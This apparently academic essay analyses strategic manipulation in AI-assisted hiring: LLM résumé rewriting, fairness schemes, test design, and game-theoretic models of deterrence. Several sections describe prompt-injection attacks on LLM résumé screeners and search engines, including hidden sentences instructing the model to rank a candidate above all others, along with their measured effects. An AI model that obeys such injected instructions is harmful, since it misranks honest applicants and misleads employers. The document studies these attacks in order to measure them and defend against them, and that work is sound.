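In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) adapted strategic classification to language models. They had eight models rewrite 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in a different occupation. For a product manager's job, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 made the unqualified résumés score about as well as the qualified originals. Weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved the average score. Some résumés scored worse after a rewrite, and a second rewrite by the same model changed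 little.

Their theory divides a résumé into fundamentals, such as skills, experience and degrees, and style, such as vocabulary and grammar. A rewrite keeps the fundamentals and replaces the style with a random draw that depends only on the model. Two applicants with the same fundamentals who use the same model are therefore equally likely to get a high-scoring rewrite, however badly either wrote the original. Rewriting is free, and each applicant submits whichever version scores higher, so a well-written original can still be an advantage. One model is better than another if its draws score at least as well on average under every scoring rule that rewards better features.

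Cohen and colleagues consider an employer that doesn't know which language model each applicant used. The employer accepts every résumé that reaches a threshold, which it sets as low as it can without accepting anyone unqualified. They prove that under this rule an applicant with a better model is at least as likely to be accepted as someone with the same original résumé and a worse model.

In the two-ticket scheme, the employer uses its own language model to rewrite each submitted résumé. The employer then scores both versions and accepts the applicant if either reaches the threshold. This protects applicants whose résumés the model makes worse.

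Consider a qualified applicant whose original résumé would fail. Let p be the probability that her own model's rewrite passes, and q the probability that the employer's does. If the draws are independent, she gets in with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose p is 0.8 for users of a better model and 0.4 for users of a worse one, and q is 0.7 for both. Each rewrite by the employer multiplies everyone's chance of rejection by 0.3, so it also multiplies the gap between the two groups by 0.3.

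| Rewrites by the employer | Better model | Worse model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.011 |

The general theorem is that, with the threshold fixed, the employer's rewrite never widens the gap for any résumé. The employer accepts qualified applicants from both groups at least as often as before. If the employer keeps rewriting, each résumé's chance of acceptance approaches either 0 or 1, and the applicant's own model stops affecting the outcome.

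These two results need different conditions. The threshold can stay fixed if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use, because the threshold already keeps out unqualified applicants who use that model. A better model might get some of them past it. The result about repeated rewriting requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best. Otherwise the gap could remain for a résumé that the applicants' best model can get past the threshold but the employer's never can. An employer that wants both guarantees therefore has to match the applicants' best model exactly, which is hard when companies keep releasing new ones.

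Repeated rewriting also works only if the threshold excludes every unqualified applicant. An unqualified applicant with a 1% chance of passing on each independent rewrite has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 50 rewrites. Real rewrites may not be independent, however. A second rewrite by the same model changed little, so the gap in the example might stop shrinking soon after the employer's first rewrite.

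An employer could instead score only its own rewrite of the submitted version. Everyone in the example would then pass with probability 0.7, so the gap would disappear at once. But users of either model would do worse than under the two-ticket scheme.

### The scheme on real résumés

Cohen and colleagues tried the scheme on 520 résumés, half from project managers and half from user interface designers. They scored the résumés for one job of each kind with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words of a résumé with those of a job description. A random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and the other half had a weaker model or none. The table shows the percentage of qualified applicants whom the employer accepted and the gap between the two groups in percentage points.

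| Job | Second group's model | Accepted, ordinary rule | Accepted, two tickets | Gap, ordinary rule | Gap, two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| Project manager | GPT-4o mini | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

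The scheme helped most when the second group had no language model. It did little when that group had GPT-4o mini, which was nearly as useful as GPT-4o. This suggests the scheme matters less as good models become free.

Even in the best case, the employer rejected 62% of the qualified applicants because it was trying to avoid false positives with a scorer that only compares words. The task was also easier than most hiring, since the employer had to tell designers from project managers, whereas a real employer has to choose among designers.

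The scheme doesn't deal with false claims or injected text. Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants won't lie about their qualifications because employers may blacklist anyone they catch. If an applicant invents a job and nobody checks, the employer's rewriting model will treat the job as fact and may describe it more persuasively than she did. A hidden instruction would reach the rewriting model as well as the screener, and a hidden list of skills could reappear in the rewrite as visible text. An employer would therefore have to remove hidden text before using the scheme.

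### Giving less weight to what applicants can change

An employer can make style count for less instead of giving every applicant good style. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that style should count for even less than the employer's own data suggest.

In their model, each applicant has a natural score η, which the employer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ, which it doesn't care about. The employer multiplies the score it sees by a weight β to decide, for example, how large a scholarship to offer. The more the score counts, the more applicants inflate it, so an applicant shows

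x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The employer's loss is the average squared difference between its decision and η. If m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the smallest possible loss at weight β is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between applicants, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

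| How the employer chooses the weight | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Expects no gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A naive employer does no better here than one that ignores the score. Re-estimating removes most of the loss, but committing to a lower weight removes a little more. At a weight of 0.68, the employer makes the best use of the scores it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm to its decisions. The lower weight also discourages gaming and makes the scores more informative, and this benefit is larger than the harm.

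Applicants game less when the weight is 0.59, so an analyst who studies the resulting data will find that the best weight is 0.74. If the employer adopts that weight, gaming increases and the best weight falls to 0.65. With further updates, it rises to 0.71 and eventually settles at 0.68. An employer that regularly retrains its screener on recent hires could lose the benefit of commitment this way without noticing.

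The advice to underweight the score depends on applicants differing in their ability to game it. If they all inflated their scores equally, the employer could subtract the same amount from each. The advice also depends on gaming ability having little value in the job. In this example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the employer is looking for, the employer should give the score more weight than the 0.68 that re-estimation would suggest. This might apply to a firm hiring people to write with language models.

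### Tests that allow for faking

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to design a test when people can secretly alter what goes into it. One of its examples is the car makers who installed devices that reduced emissions only during official tests.

Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best test has a pass mark above the standard the tester cares about. People who meet the standard but fall short of the pass mark fake their way up to it. They call this productive falsification, because it helps the tester approve the right people. Unqualified people just below the standard may also find it worth faking. To prevent this, the test passes some of them at random, just often enough that they gain nothing by faking.

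Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, applicants are spread evenly, and the real standard is 50. Passing is worth 1, and each faked point subtracts 0.016 from that. The best pass mark is 100. A qualified applicant at 50 loses 0.8 by faking her way to 100 and is sure to pass. An applicant at 49 would lose 0.816, for a net gain of 0.184, so to keep her from faking, the test has to pass her with probability 0.184 if she doesn't fake. At 40 this probability falls to 0.04, and below 37.5 it is zero. If each faked point subtracted 0.02, no unqualified applicant would gain by faking, and the test would make no mistakes.

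In this example, qualified applicants below the pass mark do equally well whether or not they fake, but the result holds only if they fake. That is a strange choice for an employer to rely on, and honest applicants would suffer for refusing to fake.

If the person being tested loses nothing by faking, no test in this model gives useful information unless it can detect the faking. A test that detects it lets the tester discount a result in proportion to the amount of faking, which penalizes the faking. A check for hidden text penalizes data injection if the employer rejects the applicants it catches. Truthful rewriting leaves no comparable trace, so the employer can't penalize it in the same way.

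Jobs usually have several requirements, and applicants can prepare for each test separately. Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, study a tester with two requirements that must never select an unqualified person. They prove that if everyone faces the same procedure, strict tests in a fixed order select as many qualified people as possible. The tester can select even more if applicants first describe themselves, perhaps to a chatbot, and are then assigned to one of two test sequences. The tester doesn't need to trust the descriptions, because neither sequence lets an unqualified person through. Every qualified person can pass at least one of the sequences. This result also requires that manipulation have a cost and that the tester know it.

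*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that giving all the tests at once can be better or worse than giving them in sequence, depending on whether applicants fake the qualities being tested or acquire them.

### Keeping to a rule that looks wrong

Many of these designs require an employer to make decisions it would later like to change. Suppose a hospital has promised to give little weight to cover letters. It then receives an excellent letter from a nurse with slightly weaker test results than her rival. Because the promise has discouraged applicants from gaming their letters, the letter is good evidence, and the hospital's best estimate may be that she is the better candidate. If she also prefers this hospital to her other options, the two are a blocking pair by that estimate. The hospital has to turn her away to preserve the rule.

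Competition makes such rules harder to use. Frankel and Kartik point out that when many colleges compete for students, one that ignores useful information puts itself at a disadvantage and does little to stop students from gaming their scores, because they are also applying elsewhere. They expect admissions to become less accurate as competition increases. The same should apply to an employer whose applicants send similar résumés to fifty firms.

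*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) examines an employer that can't commit at all and must choose how closely to test a new worker on probation. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost, and closer testing gives him more reason to do so. The employer can therefore learn only if it keeps its tests weak enough that imitation isn't worthwhile. When imitation costs little and probation is expensive, testing is pointless, and the employer hires or dismisses the worker immediately. An employer that could commit might keep the same test throughout, and might refuse to confirm a worker even when it was almost certain that he was good.

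A third party may be able to keep a promise that the employer can't. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, committing to the test is enough, and whoever reads the result can decide freely. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise finds several settings in which the best rule works through a score and leaves the final decision to someone else. A company that sells screening software could fix the weights and give employers only the score. But an employer that also reads the applications can undo the weighting, and software companies also compete with one another.

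### Checking whether applicants understand their work

If applicants can manipulate the written record, an employer can rely more on an interview. In *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, Pal and Park (2026) model how this affects what applicants learn. Researchers can either study a field in depth or use AI to write papers that they only partly understand. High-potential researchers publish many papers either way, but medium-potential ones do so only with AI. Low-potential researchers publish and understand little.

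A recruiter sees whether an applicant has many papers and whether she passed a test of understanding, such as an interview. Everyone who studied in depth passes, and some of the others pass by luck. Pal and Park find five equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither side has a reason to change on its own. In their numerical example, 30% of researchers have high potential, 50% medium and 20% low, and 90% of those who lack understanding fail the test.

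| Who studies in depth | Whom recruiters hire | Hires who understand their field |
|---|---|---|
| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes the test | 98% |
| Medium potential only | Those with few papers who pass | 96% |
| High potential only | Those with many papers who pass | 86% |
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | 0% |
| Nobody | Nobody | No hires |

If having many papers is enough to make an applicant worth hiring, recruiters hire everyone who has them, the test has no effect, and nobody studies in depth. An employer that adds a demanding interview but would hire based on the CV anyway should expect the same result.

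If papers alone aren't enough, the test can work only if it catches enough bluffers. For example, when high-potential researchers study in depth and publish many papers, the chance of catching a bluffer multiplied by the value of the job must be at least as large as the extra effort of studying in depth. In simulations where people copied whatever had worked for others, high-potential researchers rarely studied in depth when the test caught only half of the bluffers.

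Even an accurate test can fail if recruiters believe that nobody studies in depth. They then attribute every pass to luck and hire no one, so studying in depth brings no reward and nobody does it, which confirms the recruiters' belief. A single university can't easily escape this by trusting the test, because at first it would mostly hire people who had passed by luck.

More productive AI makes the problem worse. In Pal and Park's model, when high-potential researchers could use AI to produce twice the output, they stopped studying in depth even if recruiters valued each unit of output half as much as before. Pal and Park assume that nobody can fake a publication record. This assumption suits academic hiring better than other kinds because employers can check papers more easily than most claims on a résumé.

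### Letting applicants choose the interviewer

Letting applicants choose the form of their interview can give them something to exploit. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes an experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. People made all the hiring decisions.

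Applicants tend to choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. An employer can therefore learn something about applicants from their choice, much as it could from an applicant's decision to omit her grades. Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment to build a model of what happens when employers do or don't take this into account.

| Employer | Applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|
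| Ignores the choice | Choose whichever interviewer suits them | The employer loses and workers gain; it hires more people, including more poor matches |
| Uses the choice as evidence | Don't know this | The employer and able applicants gain; less able applicants lose |
| Uses the choice as evidence | Know this | The employer and able applicants gain slightly; less able applicants do worse than under random assignment |

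An employer that wants to leave applicants little to gain from manipulation could assign the interviewer instead of letting applicants choose. Combining human and AI screening also removes the choice, and it produced the best overall results in the simulations. But the comparison between the three cases comes from the model, and applicants for customer service jobs may choose differently from applicants for other work.

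### When places are limited

In most of these models, the employer judges each applicant separately and can accept any number of them. Places in a matching market are limited, so accepting one applicant means rejecting another.

Limiting the number of places changes the effect of the two-ticket scheme. Suppose 100 qualified applicants use the better model and 100 use the worse one, with the same pass rates as in the earlier example, and the employer has 60 places. Under the ordinary rule, 80 and 40 of them pass, and if the employer draws lots among those who pass, the two groups get 40 and 20 places. With one employer rewrite, 94 and 82 pass, and the groups get about 32 and 28 places. The outcome is fairer, but users of the better model lose about eight places, because the theorem for a fixed threshold guarantees only that neither group's pass rate falls. If the employer takes the 60 highest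 scores instead of drawing lots, the cutoff depends on everyone's rewrites and the theorem no longer applies.

Frankel and Kartik's advice also changes when an employer ranks applicants by a single score, because multiplying every score by 0.59 changes neither the ranking nor the reward for gaming. The employer has to move the weight from that score to something else. For example, employer X has one place and truly ranks applicants a, b and c in that order. Each applicant has one score out of ten for a supervised test and another for her letter, and c has polished hers with a language model.

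| Applicant | Test | Letter | Total if the letter counts for half | Total if the letter counts for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 6 | 7.00 | 7.50 |
| b | 7 | 6 | 6.50 | 6.75 |
| c | 6 | 8.5 | 7.25 | 6.63 |

If the letter counts for half, c comes first and takes the place. Reducing its weight to a quarter gives X its true ranking, and even a perfect letter would then leave c behind a. The lower weight could still hurt X if another applicant's letter showed a real strength that the test missed.

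X could also set a minimum score and draw lots among everyone who reached it, so nobody would gain by polishing a letter beyond that point. Frankel and Kartik mention work by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, who argue that randomness can make selection more accurate and reduce the resources spent on manipulation. In the setting of *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, however, randomising has no value. A lottery would also sometimes pass over a for b or c, even when X could tell them apart.

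The example with the letters assumes that only c polishes hers.

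## Whether competition cancels the gains from manipulation

If a and b also polish their letters to 8.5, and the letter counts for half, the totals become 8.25, 7.75 and 7.25, and X again ranks all three correctly. This suggests that manipulation is a minor problem that competition corrects. Few applicants hide text in their résumés, real differences in quality limit its effect, and a trick stops helping once many people use it. If so, employers can mostly ignore the problem.

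The main evidence for this view comes from Baxi and colleagues, who let several applicants in the same pool add text at once. Their results support parts of it. However, they measured only how the applicants who added text fared, and the case for leaving the problem alone also depends on how the other applicants fare.

### Ten résumés and one added sentence

Baxi and colleagues used synthetic résumés for one IT support job, which asked for at least five years of experience. A model ranked ten résumés at a time, with no ties. In equal pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In mixed pools, half had five years and half had ten.

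The researchers then added a sentence to one or more résumés. The descriptive version describes the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The instructive version tells the model to classify her as better than all the other applicants, whatever the résumé contains. The model received plain text, so the results apply both to visible sentences and to hidden ones that survive text extraction. The researchers ran 100 rounds with a single injection and 30 rounds for each setting with several injections, and shuffled the résumés each time. The table shows the effect of a single injection in an equal pool.

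| Model | Sentence | Average gain in places | Injections that improved the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.4 | 60% |

The average rank in a pool of ten is 5.5, so a sentence that always put its author first would gain her 4.5 places on average. The average gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to that, even when the sentence only praised the candidate. The GPT-4o-mini figures for the descriptive sentence are odd, because if only 7.4% of injections improved a rank, those must have gained at least 8.6 places on average to produce the overall gain, and the most anyone can gain is nine.

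As more candidates in a pool of equally strong candidates added the sentence, the average gain with DeepSeek fell steadily and came close to zero once about eight of the ten had it. The share of injections that improved a candidate's rank fell in the same way. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with the instructive sentence but responded weakly to the descriptive one throughout. Gains also shrank in mixed pools as more of either the stronger or the weaker candidates added text.

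### Whether better qualifications protect an applicant

Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, though it occasionally lifts a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Their figures for the number of places gained from a single injection are mostly consistent with this conclusion.

| Model and sentence | Equal pool | Mixed pool, stronger candidate injects | Mixed pool, weaker candidate injects | Average for the mixed pool |
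|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, descriptive | 4.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, instructive | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, descriptive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructive | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The second row doesn't fit the conclusion. With the instructive sentence, DeepSeek moved weaker candidates up 6.5 places on average, and 93% of these injections improved the candidate's rank. If the model ranks the five stronger candidates first when nobody injects, the weaker ones start at eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places takes them to between first and second. On average, at most two of those places can come from overtaking other weaker candidates, so a weaker candidate who injected must have passed about 4.5 of the five stronger ones, far more than an occasional upset.

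The stronger candidates gained only two places because they started in third place on average and could not rise above first. Averaged over both groups, the instructive sentence raised candidates' ranks by as much in a mixed pool as in an equal one. Five extra years of experience gave honest candidates almost no protection against those who used it.

Newer models have replaced both of these. Roy and colleagues tested more recent models, but with only one manipulated résumé at a time. There seems to be no newer test with several injectors in one pool, so the evidence about competition still comes from older models.

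### Why the average gain has to vanish

The ranks in a pool of ten always add up to 55, so if one applicant gains 4.2 places, the other nine lose an average of about 0.47. If all ten add the sentence, their average gain is zero, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Part of the decline that Baxi and colleagues found is therefore arithmetic and is not evidence of how the model treats the text.

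A gain of zero also doesn't remove the incentive to inject. It means that applicants do as well as they would if nobody injected, but each applicant can only make her own choice, given what the others do.

Suppose the sentence always moves an applicant above everyone who doesn't use it and otherwise leaves the order unchanged. Her average rank in a pool of ten equal candidates is as follows.

| Others who inject | Her rank if she injects | Her rank if she abstains | Advantage of injecting | Gain compared with a pool where nobody injects |
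|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The last column shows the kind of gain that Baxi and colleagues measured, and it falls to zero. But in every row, injecting the sentence leaves her 4.5 places higher than not injecting it. When few applicants inject, the sentence lifts her above the others, and when most do, it keeps her from dropping below them. Baxi and colleagues write that competition removes the sentence's marginal value, but a falling gain among those who inject doesn't establish that.

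A small average gain can also hide a large loss. If k applicants inject and gain g places each on average, each of the 10 − k who abstain loses

kg / (10 − k)

places on average. When nine applicants gain 0.2 places each, the tenth loses 1.8.

One reported result does support the reassuring view. Under the table's assumptions, if eight of ten applicants inject, two-thirds of them should still rank higher than they would if no one injected. Baxi and colleagues report that the share was close to zero at that level of injection. DeepSeek may have largely stopped ranking résumés higher for containing the sentence once most of them did, perhaps because eight candidates can't all be better than everyone else. If so, the two who abstained lost little, and competition weakened the incentive to inject. Their ranks would show whether this happened, but Baxi and colleagues say they did not model the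 effect on candidates who don't inject.

### Products that compete for a recommendation

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) studied the same problem in search engines that use language models to recommend products. They put up web pages for invented products and hid instructions to the model in some of them. In one test, an instruction made Bing's chatbot 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera as a comparable one.

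They then had four products compete and varied how many of the pages contained an attack. A product did better by attacking than by not attacking, however many others attacked. But when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

This experiment includes the comparison missing from the résumé study, and it found that competition did not remove the incentive to manipulate. Hiring differs in that a strict ranking always puts somebody first, whereas a search engine can recommend nothing, so all the products can lose at once. The closest parallel in hiring is an employer that rejects the whole pool and advertises again.

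The average gain from visible rewriting also shrinks as more people use it, as it did in the résumé pools. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite product descriptions and web pages so that a search engine's model would cite them earlier. The best method moved shop products up 0.36 places when a single seller used it, and the average gain fell towards zero as adoption spread to all the sellers. But this average also covered only those who used the method, and changes in rank must average to zero once every seller uses it.

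Most of their rewriting methods had no measurable effect even for a single user. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the search engine's model, all ten methods moved shop products down the ranking on average. By contrast, putting a product first in the prompt moved it up 2.8 places with GPT-4o-mini. Some tricks may therefore be harmless because they never worked, rather than because competition cancelled their gains.

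### The choice each applicant faces

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models such contests, and its model fits hiring with one change. Hu assumes that the prize shrinks when both attacks work, because users lose trust in the search engine. A job keeps its value, so this version drops that assumption. Two equally good applicants compete for a job worth 1 to each of them. Injecting text works with probability p and costs c, which can include effort and worry. If it works for only one applicant, she gets the job. Otherwise each has an even chance. The table shows the first applicant's expected payoff.

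| | Rival abstains | Rival injects |
|---|---|---|
| She abstains | 1/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| She injects | (1 + p)/2 − c | 1/2 − c |

An applicant gains p/2 − c by injecting, whether or not her rival injects. With p at 0.8 and c at 0.1, injecting raises her payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 if her rival abstains, and from 0.1 to 0.4 if her rival injects. Both therefore inject and get 0.4 each, although each would have had 0.5 if neither had injected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

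If injecting the text has no downside, the game is no longer quite a prisoner's dilemma. Both applicants still have a reason to inject it, but they end up with 0.5 each, the same as if neither had. So the reassuring view is right when the applicants are equal and all of them inject the text.

Applicants who refuse to use prompt injection are worse off when others use it. In the market of a, b and c, suppose that b and c both fool the screener at X and a does not. X ranks b first, then c, then a. Under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, b gets X, a gets Y, and c stays at Z. Applicant a can win back the place at X by injecting too, which restores the true order. Competition then cancels the manipulation, but only because the best applicant also cheats to get the place she deserved. Her only risk is detection, because deferred acceptance respects improvements, meaning that a higher ranking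 never gives an applicant a worse match.

People sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by playing it repeatedly. Hu studies players who cooperate until one of them attacks and then attack for ever. In the hiring version, this can keep both honest only if each values the next round at least

1 − 2c/p

times as much as the current one. With the numbers above, that is 0.75. If the text is free, it is 1, so no amount of patience is enough when later rounds count for even slightly less. The arrangement also requires the same rivals to keep meeting and to see what the other did. Applicants for a job rarely know who else applied, let alone what is hidden in the other files.

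If injecting text has no downside for the applicant, a defence that reduces p from 0.8 to 0.08 makes the advantage of injecting ten times smaller, but still positive. To make abstaining the better choice, the employer has to add a downside.

### How much detection it takes

Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* quotes recruiters who warn that hidden prompts will probably lead to rejection. It also repeats the story of a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications before adding a hidden prompt, and six from 30 afterward. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and people whose hidden text achieved nothing are less likely to make the news. But other applicants hear such stories, and the prompt she used went viral.

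To see what would deter them, suppose the employer detects each injection with probability d and rejects the applicant. She also suffers a further loss F, measured in jobs, for example because the employer blacklists her. Undetected text always beats an honest rival of equal quality, and if both applicants use it undetected, each has an even chance. If her rival abstains, injecting gives her 1 − d − dF and abstaining gives her 1/2, so abstaining pays when

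d(1 + F) > 1/2.

If an applicant's rival injects a prompt, abstaining gives her an expected payoff of d, the probability that the employer catches the rival, because she gets the job whenever that happens. Injecting gives her (1 − d²)/2 − dF, where F is the penalty for being caught. Abstaining becomes the better choice at a slightly lower detection rate than it does when the rival abstains.

| Further loss if caught | Detection rate needed if the rival abstains | Detection rate needed if the rival injects |
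|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 41% |
| Worth one job | 25% | 24% |
| Worth four jobs | 10% | 10% |

Rejection deters applicants less when they had little chance anyway. An opening attracts about 250 applications, according to Entrepreneur. If undetected injected text raises an applicant's chance from 2% to 6%, and rejection is the only penalty, the employer has to catch more than two-thirds of injections before applicants do better by not injecting. If being caught also brings a lasting penalty worth a tenth as much as the job, that threshold falls to 25%. A small lasting penalty can therefore deter manipulation more than a large improvement in the detector.

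If an employer rejected everyone its detector flagged, some applicants might reword their instructions and write them openly, and Barach's detector missed instructions of that kind. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) studies a similar response to detectors of machine-written text. It proves that a detector with a penalty never increases the use of language models if users can't disguise their text, or if disguise gets no easier as the text becomes more detectable. Without a condition like these, the proof doesn't establish whether use will rise or fall.

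An employer that only deletes hidden text imposes no penalty, so trying still pays as long as some of it gets through.

### How many applicants say they do it

Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of résumés, a share that rose in 2024 and then fell. Press reports give a much higher figure, saying that 41% of job seekers use prompt injection. That figure comes from a survey by the recruiting platform Greenhouse, whose *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) states that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers "admit to using prompt injections, hidden text designed to bypass AI filters". Of the rest, 52% said they were considering it.

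*Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025), a Fortune article about the survey, gives figures of 65% for IT and 54% for banking or finance. It presents these as shares of the people who use prompt injection, but they add up to more than 100%, so they are presumably the shares of job seekers in each industry who use it.

Greenhouse asked people whether they use hidden text, while Zhang and colleagues counted résumé files that contain it. Both results could be correct if the 41% had hidden text in only about one application in forty, but that seems unlikely, because someone who has made such a file can send it everywhere with no extra effort. Some respondents may have taken "prompt injection" to mean copying keywords from the job advertisement into visible text, or using a chatbot prompt to write the résumé. Greenhouse's announcement defines the term but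 doesn't include the question that respondents saw. The company's count of its own files is also much lower than 41%, at 1%.

In the same survey, 22% of American hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés. Even a 1% rate of hidden text could explain this, because a manager who checks 25 résumés would then have a 22% chance of finding at least one that contains it. The measured 1% could be too low, because detectors miss some cases and ManpowerGroup reports about 10%, but no rate found in actual files is close to 41%.

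The reassuring view claims both that injection is rare and that competition cancels its gains, but these claims are in tension. Rarity limits how many employers are affected, but it also leaves each injector with nearly the full benefit. If 1% of applicants inject, a pool of ten contains no injector 90% of the time and more than one less than half a percent of the time, so an applicant who injects rarely meets a rival who could cancel her gain. A pool of 250 would contain two or three injectors on average, still only 1% of the pool.

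Even if 41% of applicants injected text, only about four in a pool of ten would do so. Under the earlier table's assumptions, each would still gain three places, two-thirds of the maximum. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, the gains came close to zero only when about 80% of applicants injected text, twice the survey's figure. The experiment also did not test skills and keywords, which make up most of the hidden text in real résumés. The model may have discounted praise because every résumé contained it. With lists of skills, the ranks would still add up to 55, but a model might not discount the lists for that reason.

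### An experiment that would settle it

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting content into AI-generated answers, recommends testing a method with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the documents using it, and measuring the effect on the documents that don't use it.

For hiring, a researcher could take a pool of résumés whose quality experts have judged and add the injected text to a random share of them. She would then run the screener with and without the text in one applicant's résumé, keeping everything else the same. The difference between that applicant's two ranks measures the incentive to inject when that share of applicants does so. If the difference shrinks to nothing as more rivals inject, competition removes the reason to manipulate. If it stays the same while the average gain falls, competition reduces the gains but not the reason to manipulate.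 The researcher should also record how often the applicant reaches the shortlist and how many of the best candidates are on it, because a change from ninth place to sixth may not affect who is shortlisted.

Baxi and colleagues may already have the data to show whether competition cancels the gains for their two models. In each round they fixed the number of injected résumés, ran every combination of that many, and saved the model's full rankings. For any candidate and any set of rivals who inject, the files should therefore contain one ranking in which she injects and one in which she abstains. Comparing the two would not require running the models again.

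Current models would need a new test, with real file formats, hidden skills as well as hidden sentences, and more than one kind of job. An employer could run it on applications for jobs it has already filled, so no applicant would be harmed.

Such a test would show what applicants have reason to do, but they may behave differently. To see what they do, an employer could tell a random half of its applicants, before they apply, that it checks for hidden text and rejects anyone who uses it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that fear of detection explains the recent fall in hidden text, and a lower rate in the warned half would support that explanation. If 1% of unwarned applicants use hidden text, the employer would need about 5,000 applicants in each half to have a good chance of noticing a fall to 0.5% among those warned.

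## Whether strategy-proof mechanisms work when language models report the preferences

A language model can also act as an applicant's delegate, submitting a preference list to a clearinghouse or negotiating with employers. The delegate may submit a false list, by mistake or to gain an advantage. The other side may also deceive the delegate, so that it submits a sincere list based on false information. Strategy-proofness removes the reason to submit a false list, but it doesn't prevent the other side from deceiving the delegate.

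One expectation about false lists is that matching theory will describe models better than it describes people, because models can follow the logic of a mechanism that confuses people. The opposite expectation is that models will exploit every weakness that people overlook.

### Other ways to turn lists into matches

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested both expectations on deferred acceptance and four other mechanisms.

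The Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools once used, makes every acceptance final. Applicants apply to their first choices, and each employer fills its places with the best applicants. Rejected applicants then try their next choices, but only employers with places left can take them. An applicant who wastes her first choice on a job she can't get may find that her second choice has already been filled.

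In top trading cycles, each applicant points to her favourite employer and each employer points to its favourite applicant. At least one loop always forms. Every applicant in a loop gets the employer she points to, and the process repeats with those who remain. So two applicants can swap if each is the favourite of the employer the other wants. An employer keeps pointing to its favourite applicant until she has a match, so she risks nothing by trying for better employers first. This makes the mechanism strategy-proof for applicants.

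Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts by running ordinary deferred acceptance. It then looks for an applicant whom an employer held for a while, turning others away, and later rejected. Being held did not help her, but it may have set off a chain of rejections that hurt others. The procedure deletes that employer from her list and runs deferred acceptance again, repeating this until it finds no more such applicants. Deleting employers from an applicant's list in this way never changes her own match.

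The last mechanism, random serial dictatorship, puts the applicants in random order and gives each the best remaining employer on her list. It does not use the employers' rankings.

One of the study's markets, with five applicants and five employers, shows how much the choice of mechanism matters. The table shows where each applicant's assigned employer ranks on her own list.

| Applicant | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Top trading cycles | Boston, all honest | Boston, applicant 5 lies |
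|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | 5th | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 2 | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 3 | 4th | 1st | 1st | 1st | 5th |
| 4 | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 5 | 4th | 3rd | 5th | 5th | 4th |

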